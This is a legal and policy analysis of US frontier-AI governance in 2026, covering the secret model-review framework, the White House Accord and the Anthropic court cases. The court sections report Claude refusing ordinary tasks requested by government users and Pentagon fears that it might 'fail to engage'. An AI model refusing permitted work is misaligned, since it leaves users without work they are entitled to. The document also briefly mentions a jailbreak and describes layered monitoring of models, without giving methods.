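President Trump called off a first signing of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed on 2 June, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to what it calls a "covered frontier model".

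A model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The order doesn't state the threshold but tells officials to develop a classified benchmarking process and set one. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order does not list NIST among the bodies that the NSA director has to consult, although NIST's CAISI has done most of the government's published work on testing commercial models.

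This definition considers only cyber capabilities, so it would apparently not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The definition is also hard for a developer to apply alone. A company can count the computing power it has used in a training run, but it cannot run a classified test on its own model, so it has to ask the government whether the model qualifies.

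The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for this. A developer would first ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. A partner might be an electricity company that uses the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals can use the same model to look for them.

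The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though news outlets, including CBS News, often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the time between the partner release and the public release, and it does not give the government the right to decide when that time ends.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House likewise wrote in a social media post quoted by PBS, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". It said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

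Section 3(c) is a weak legal protection, though. It only limits how officials can interpret the order's own section on frontier models. Under section 5, agencies keep every power they hold under other laws, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Commerce could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have relied on section 3(c) in a lawsuit. The export controls contradict the policy that section 3(c) expresses, and the Center for American Progress calls them a stark contradiction of the clause. But Commerce imposed them under a separate statute, which the clause does not restrict.

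### The launch of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after Commerce took Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. On 26 June, OpenAI announced a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners instead of a general release. In its notice, which the Center for American Progress quotes, OpenAI said that the government had asked for this and that it had told officials who the partners were.

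OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news", said the company had planned an open launch, and promised to work with the government to reach general availability as fast as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch".

No law required OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Commerce had not imposed a licence requirement on the model, and the framework called for in the executive order did not yet exist. The request also went further than the order's procedure, which covers a period of government access before trusted partners receive a model. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and the request delayed its release to the public.

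It is unclear what the green light consisted of. Officials may only have withdrawn a request for a delay on 8 July, but Altman's post reads as though OpenAI would not launch until the government was satisfied. A formal licence would have left a record of what OpenAI had to prove and whether it had done so. Nobody outside the discussions knows what changed between 26 June and 8 July to make the model acceptable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the public cannot tell what made GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 too dangerous to release, or what would have made them safe enough.

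### The unpublished August framework

According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly proposed edits. Officials finished the framework by 1 August and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it.

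The White House decided not to publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would receive the details. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release in a letter that Semafor reported. As far as public records show, the White House has not released it.

We can infer some of the framework's contents from the order. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework is supposed to set confidentiality and security rules for government access to a model and identify the trusted partners. CBS News adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether a company took part. Altman volunteered in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the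 process "productive".

Other details come from unnamed sources. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top products of US developers. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) says that open-source models are exempt, citing sources who spoke to Axios. If so, the framework does not cover open-source releases, the only kind that a later order cannot reverse.

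The Blaze also says that a company's own employees face limits on using a new model during the 30-day review. This would significantly extend the executive order, which does not mention internal deployment. But the claim is second-hand, and it is hard to see why companies that helped edit the framework would have accepted the limits.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The group complains that the government built the process without any legal authority and has not disclosed a legal basis for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

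On 30 October the government refused to hand over the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this was despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government withheld partly on national-security grounds.

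Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is from the day before OpenAI's limited preview, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted.

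This is fairly good evidence that officials as well as companies decide who gets a model early. It doesn't show whether officials ever rejected a name, or whether a company needed their agreement before a general release. Some of the messages may concern Mythos 5, whose users Commerce was approving under its export controls in late June.

The last record is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government cited this draft when Protect Democracy asked for records on the framework's legal basis. If officials have nothing else, they are probably relying on the President's order rather than a statute. That would be enough for a voluntary programme, since the government can ask companies to take part without special permission from Congress, but not for a compulsory one.

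The secrecy could also affect Britain. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI depends on developers' consent for early access, and most of those developers are American, so a US confidentiality rule could end that access without any decision by the UK government.

Semafor's column defends some of the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and that the practical use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. A government would want to keep some findings secret, particularly a new hacking technique it could use itself. This is a good reason to classify the test results but a weaker one to hide the procedure, because a foreign intelligence service would gain little from knowing, for instance, whether a company may release its model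 on the thirty-first day.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps work together. The government sets a secret standard, helps choose the early users, and tells companies when they may release a model to everyone else. After the export order, a company that receives a request knows what may happen if it refuses. The think tank also worries that officials could use secret rules to favour one political party, giving it early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other.

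The Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction, calling the process "technically voluntary" but a "licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes AI licensing, but argues that this version may be worse than an openly compulsory one. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines, must base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. A company that disagrees with a request to delay its model has no published standard to cite and nowhere to appeal. In June, a Cato analyst had been more hopeful, telling PBS that the order was "a step in the right direction", though he was already concerned about how vaguely it described the models it covered.

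The two think tanks want different remedies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the President a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Cato wants a statute mainly to limit the government to acting on significant risks and to put checks on its decisions.

However, a company remains legally free to refuse. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the government would have needed some other law to act against it. Export controls were the obvious candidate, though untested in court.

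Companies may also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government testers can find flaws that the developer missed, and companies can cite the review to reassure customers. Three of the largest developers also helped edit the framework. A company's agreement to wait is therefore poor evidence that it had no choice.

The reply is correct about the law. The critics' claim is about what would happen to a company that refused a review, and there is little public evidence on this. The closest case is Anthropic's in June, if officials are right that it refused to pause Fable 5 before they sent the export order. But the officials were reacting to a specific jailbreak in a model already on sale, and they might not send such an order to a company that only skipped a review.

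A clearer test would be a case in which a developer declined to submit a covered model and released it with no known jailbreak. No such case has become public. If Commerce took no action, the programme would look voluntary in practice as well as in law. If Commerce sent the developer an "is informed" letter the following week, that would show the critics were right.

Records of what officials told OpenAI in June would also help, because a request backed by a warning about export controls is very different from one backed by a test result. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's July warning to developers outside the programme supports the critics, but it was general and came after OpenAI had agreed to wait.

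The framework's text could settle part of the argument if it states what happens when the government doesn't answer. A company that needed a licence would have to keep waiting, while one that only had to give advance notice could go ahead once the period ended. The executive order's limit of "up to 30 days" suggests advance notice. OpenAI looked more like a company waiting for permission in June, but that was before the framework, so its conduct may not reflect the current rules. For now, it seems that officials can often delay a large American developer's model by asking, but that they have no power under this programme to block one.

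### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the President's preferred term for AI). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement.

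These standards are not legally binding, though CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called them "morally binding". PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the Accord also does not require companies to publish their audit results. The government does not appoint the auditor, so an auditor who found a serious problem would report it to the company's board, and no official would gain the power to stop the model.

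The Accord may still have some indirect legal force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that breaks a public promise. For example, if a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had never hired one, the FTC could treat that statement as deceptive. A developer that openly withdrew from the Accord would be much harder to pursue, because it would no longer be misleading anyone. Cato also notes that the Accord does not explain when the government may intervene in the market or what tools it may use.

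Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its other members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. It reports to the President and his chief of staff. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) says the force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI, so its deadline would be around the start of February 2027.

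A presidential announcement alone cannot give a task force the power to forbid a release, but the task force's members keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's agency can investigate a company whether or not the task force exists. Bringing him together with intelligence and defence officials could make it easier for them to act against the same developer at once.

On 3 December members of the Force met the companies that had signed the Accord and set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would put their internal controls in place. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the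 board committees, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the end of January.

A company that misses one of these dates faces no penalty under the Accord. But the dates make its promises more specific, which could help the FTC if the company falsely claimed to have met a deadline.

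## How US courts limit orders against AI developers

No court ruled on the June export order, but two courts have ruled on an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded its models from defence work. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September. Neither version stopped Anthropic from training or selling a model, but the rulings are the best evidence of how judges would treat an order that did.

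### What the designation forbids

The contract dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

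Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March.

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the military's most sensitive information systems, such as those used for intelligence or built into weapons. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives a similar power over federal purchasing. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them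 in Pentagon work. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* explains that contractors may still use Claude for other customers.

Both statutes govern what the government buys. They give the Pentagon no authority over a training run in Anthropic's data centres or a sale to a hospital, because neither is a defence purchase. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, while the Pentagon was excluding its products.

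The exclusion can still be expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner switched to a rival model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

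Hegseth's post could have done far more damage to Anthropic than the formal designations. Amazon, for example, works for the military, so obeying the post literally would have required it to stop renting Anthropic the machines that train and run Claude. But the government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute authorised this part of the order, and they did not defend it. The concession weakens the Institute for Law & AI's prediction that such a ban would probably survive in court, at least when an official announces the ban instead of writing it into procurement rules.

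### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided the section 3252 case on 27 August, ruling for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech.

A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech substantially motivated the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon argued that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic publicly criticised it.

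Lin did not believe this. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote after the social media posts. He said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its model, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage. Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years, and during that time the Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance.

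Lin also held that the statute did not apply to Anthropic. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She read this to mean hidden attacks, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly during a negotiation.

The technical evidence hurt the government's case just as much. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contradict this. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

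The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters contained no such discussion. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael had written it instead.

Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that the President's order was ultra vires (beyond his legal authority), a claim of interest to any developer facing a block. She also said repeatedly that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

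### The Washington ruling

Anthropic's challenge under FASCSA went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk quotes the judges, who compared "financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of military AI supplies "during an active military conflict".

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. FASCSA applies to the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition,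 as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that definition, the company's good intentions did not matter.

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority cited Claude's past refusals to do tasks government users had requested, and a disagreement over whether the contract allowed a particular overseas operation. Katsas worried that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter an installed model. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

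The judges rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. They also rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told the company that it was excluded and why, and had let it object afterwards.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant FASCSA for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

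Her objection is strong, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training is manipulation, the statute's definition covers almost every AI supplier, and the only remaining limit is whether the Pentagon can plausibly describe the refusals as dangerous. The majority would answer that the military must know whether its software will work, whatever the supplier's motives. That is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a weaker one for labelling the company a security risk and forbidding other contractors to use its product in defence work.

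On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No ruling has become public, so the Pentagon's exclusion remains in force.

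### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Suppose a company sells the army a navigation device that it has openly designed not to plot routes across private land. Section 3252, as Lin reads it, does not apply, because the company is not an adversary sabotaging the device. But the company has "manipulated" the device in Katsas's sense, because it has arranged how the device works. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions because of this difference in wording.

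The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the President's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempted boycott, both announced in angry posts. The Washington court reviewed only an exclusion from Pentagon work. A judge could consistently find that the broad measures were punishment and that the narrow one was a response to the contract dispute.

On motive, though, the rulings are hard to reconcile. The same officials made both designations in the same week, over the same dispute. Lin found that the refusal of a contract term would not by itself have led to the measures, while the Washington majority found that this refusal was the reason for the exclusion.

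Judicial deference probably explains part of this. Judges usually accept the government's predictions about national security because officials have secret information and expertise that courts lack. Lin acknowledged this but still wanted an "articulable basis" for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the Washington majority asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable.

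For example, Lin and the Washington majority weighed Claude's past refusals differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice in this and gave it little weight. The Washington majority treated refusals of government tasks as evidence that restrictions in a model could interfere with official work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says Anthropic had later resolved those refusals.

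A developer should be in a stronger position against a shutdown order than against either designation, because the government would be acting as a regulator forbidding sales to anyone, not as a customer choosing a supplier. Courts give the government more freedom to react to what its contractors say when it acts as a customer. Lin found that the government had gone well beyond ending a contract, and therefore applied the stricter free-speech test. Officials defending a block on a public release could cite the Washington ruling for deference on security risks, but not for the extra freedom that a buyer has.

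A developer could also challenge an export order as retaliation, which is one of the few arguments available to it because the claim rests on the Constitution. The developer would have a serious case if Commerce sent an "is informed" letter days after its chief executive criticised the administration, and officials' emails mentioned the criticism. If officials instead had a test result showing a dangerous ability and had not mentioned politics, the claim would probably fail.

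### Are model weights speech?

Anthropic's lawsuits concerned what the company had said about its models. An order against publishing weights would also raise the question of whether the weights themselves are speech. If they are, the order could be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens.

American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge in Wisconsin did bar a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere,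 and no higher court ruled on the ban.

The closest software cases come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption and treated posting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion while giving applicants no prompt way to challenge a decision in court.

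The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* ruling when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide again. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though its argument is influential.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export the code in a printed book without a licence but would need one to post it online. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that courts should consider what the code does when a computer runs it, and sent the case back to a lower court to weigh the government's interest in national security.

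A developer could argue from these cases that weights deserve the same protection as source code. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, study how a model represents ideas, and build on the work. A scientist who posts weights beside a paper is therefore taking part in a scientific discussion, much as Bernstein was. Most people can't read weights, but the Sixth Circuit did not think it mattered that most people can't read source code either.

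The government would reply that weights are closer to a machine than to an essay. A programmer can read source code and understand the ideas in it, but nobody can learn how to make a vaccine by reading several billion numbers. A training run produced those numbers, not a person. Even the *Bernstein* majority limited its reasoning to source code and did not decide whether object code is speech. Weights seem more like object code than source code, although researchers examine them directly to learn how models work.

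A court might not need to choose between these views. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against posting it. The order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed, so the court applied a more lenient test called intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to.

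If courts treated weights this way, a ban on publishing all models trained with more than a set amount of compute would be vulnerable, since many of those models may be harmless. A ban on one set of weights that tests had shown could, for example, plan attacks on power stations would be much more likely to survive. An order based on the opinions a model expresses would face a far stricter test.

### Publishing weights compared with selling access

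Suppose government testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks with little human help. The developer plans to either publish the weights or start selling remote access on Monday, and officials want to block the release.

If the developer plans to publish, it has a fairly strong speech claim, because *Bernstein* and *Junger* both concerned posting information for anyone to read. The export regulations also generally don't apply to software and technology published without restriction, and the Biden administration's short-lived control on model weights excluded published ones. The government would therefore have to explain how a rule that exempts published material can forbid publishing it.

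But the government's security argument is also strongest against the release of model weights, because it cannot recall them afterward and users can remove any safeguards from their own copies. A narrower order, such as one requiring a better filter, would therefore not work. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would want to know whether a narrower order would work, so this argument might persuade even a judge who considers weights to be speech.

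Irreversibility would also matter early in the lawsuit, when a judge decides whether to suspend the order until trial. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend a government demand that kept files for 3D-printed guns off the internet, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. The majority pointed out that if it let the files go online, they would stay there even if the government later won. A judge could apply the same reasoning to the release of model weights.

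If the developer plans to sell access to the model, its own speech claim is weaker, because the order would stop a commercial service and the developer would not be trying to communicate the weights to anyone. It could argue that the model's answers are speech, or that customers have a right to receive them. Courts have hardly begun to consider these arguments. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

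But the government has more ways to reduce the danger without banning access entirely. It could require the developer to screen customers, block hacking requests or limit sales to approved organisations, as Commerce did with Mythos 5. A developer could point to these options and ask why officials went further. The government can also act later, since the developer can end access whenever a court or agency orders it to. So a judge might reasonably give the government less time to justify an order against access, and be more willing to suspend it.

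### Due process before and after a shutdown

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk that the government has made a mistake, and the burden that more careful procedures would place on the government.

In the California case, the interests at stake were Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for government work. A developer facing a shutdown would have at least as strong an interest, because it would lose an existing business. The risk of mistakes may also be high with AI. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the error if anyone had asked.

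The government would therefore normally have to notify the developer, disclose the unclassified evidence, and allow at least a written reply before a shutdown takes effect. Lin drew this standard partly from *Hesai v. Department of Defense*, an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision about the Pentagon's labelling of a Chinese laser-sensor maker as a military company. Officials can withhold classified evidence, but they cannot skip the whole procedure just by citing national security.

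Officials can act without warning if they show a particular need for speed. For instance, courts let the government freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank account this way because the group could otherwise move the money. An order to stop weights from going online that evening would fit this reasoning well, but not an order against a model that had been on sale for three months, over a flaw officials had known about for two months.

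After an emergency shutdown, the developer should promptly receive the reasons and a real chance to contest them before the agency, and a court should be able to hear its constitutional claims. Lutnick's June letter would have been a hard case under these requirements, because it took effect at once and, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the concern. Lin's approach would require the government to prove that it could not have waited even a day or two for a reply. The Washington majority might have accepted an explanation and a chance to object soon afterwards.

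The two courts also disagree about whether to excuse officials who skip a required step. Lin refused to excuse the Pentagon's omissions because a fuller process might have changed Hegseth's mind. The Washington majority, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, excused them because more process "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision". Anthropic argues in its petition that this conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's own precedents. The majority's reasoning also seems to reward an official for making up his mind in advance.

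A developer that wins only because it was denied a proper hearing may have to keep its model offline while the agency holds one. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had denied the company a proper hearing, but it left the designation in place and sent it back for a new decision. Lin cancelled Anthropic's section 3252 designation because she found it wrong in substance as well as procedure.

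## US emergency and defence-production powers

To block an American model nationwide, a president would need an authority other than export controls, which depend on the model's foreign users, or the Pentagon's supply-chain powers, which depend on what the government buys. The main candidates are the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a set of Commerce Department rules on foreign technology, and section 706 of the Communications Act. There is no public record of anyone using them to stop an AI model. Congress wrote these laws to deal with shortages, foreign threats and wartime communications, so they are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous American model.

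### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Presidents now use it mostly to increase industrial production. In October 2026, President Trump invoked it to offer financial support for oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth was also trying to obtain a product, rather than stop one, when he threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

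The Defense Production Act lets the President act to promote the "national defense". Congress has repeatedly widened that term, and the requirement is easy to meet. The Institute for Law & AI cites guidance that says the Act's main powers can help protect against cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics. The guidance comes from the federal committee that coordinates use of the Act. Acting against a model that was helping people attack power stations would surely qualify.

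The Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. The annual defence bill of December 2025 extended the Act to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress then moved the date to 11 December in a funding bill, H.R. 6500, which Trump signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

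On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began moving another funding bill towards a vote, and it may also carry this year's defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that senators were still negotiating the text. Either the funding part or the defence part could include an extension, since Congress has used both kinds of bill for extensions in the past year.

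The Act also lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new priority contracts but can continue those already awarded. A president who faced a dangerous model during a lapse would have to use another legal authority.

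### Demanding information from developers

The government has used the Defense Production Act on AI developers, but only to require information from them. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which apparently relied on this section, required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department said it had begun requiring these reports by late January 2024.

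Some Republican officials and libertarian commentators questioned whether this was legal. One objection was that the Act covers production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI found such arguments doubtful but agreed that Biden had used section 705 unusually aggressively. BIS had mostly used it for one-off industry surveys, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, whereas Biden wanted ongoing reports. President George H. W. Bush had objected even to the surveys, saying when Congress renewed the Act in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime intruded on the people who owned and worked in American businesses.

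Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on its reporting requirement. A president could bring the requirement back without Congress, because section 705 has not changed. Wilfully refusing to answer would then be a crime, but a developer that reported an alarming test result could still lawfully release the model unless officials had some other power to stop it.

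### Directing contracts and computing power

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers that the government might use to stop a model's training or deployment. Under the priorities power, the government can require a company to accept a federal contract and complete it before its other work. If the army places a priority order for radios, the factory has to fill it before a shop's order, even if the shop ordered first. Under the allocations power, the President can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence.

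The Defense Production Act's terms "materials", "services" and "facilities" cover much of what a developer needs. The Act defines facilities to include all types of buildings except farms, places of worship and private homes, so a data centre qualifies. Renting out computing power is plausibly a service, and chips are materials. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials could turn Title I of the Act into a partial licensing system for training runs by allocating scarce chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or by ordering the other developers to put different work ahead of building dangerous models.

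Commerce's regulations under the Act suggest that the government could also forbid work outright. They let officials issue a directive that requires a company to stop producing an item or prohibits the use of selected facilities. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set a recent precedent for a prohibition in April 2020, when it used the allocations power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. This conflicts with the memorandum's statement that the government has not used that power since the Cold War.

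The main weakness of using Title I against a model is that switching the model off would not supply anything. The agency kept masks in the country because American hospitals were short of them, and Commerce's regulations likewise reserve allocation orders mainly for cases where supply is too low to meet defence needs. Critics of Biden's reporting requirements complained that the Act concerns production. That complaint was weak because section 705 plainly covers information, but it is much stronger against a shutdown.

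Title I also has a scarcity condition for controls on a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute's text applies it only to those controls. Advanced chips might meet the condition, but model weights would not, because anyone who holds them can easily copy them.

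The government could try to avoid this problem by taking the computers instead of banning the model. The Pentagon could, for example, give a cloud company a priority order for all the machines running a model, to search military software for the flaws that the model was exploiting. The company would have to serve the Pentagon first, and the model would go offline for lack of hardware. This is closer to an ordinary use of the Act than a ban is. But it would work only if the government had a real use for the machines, and the developer could look for other machines to rent.

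Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would have reason to take the threat of prison seriously. Officials can also ask a court for an injunction. They cannot seize a data centre under the Act, because Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953.

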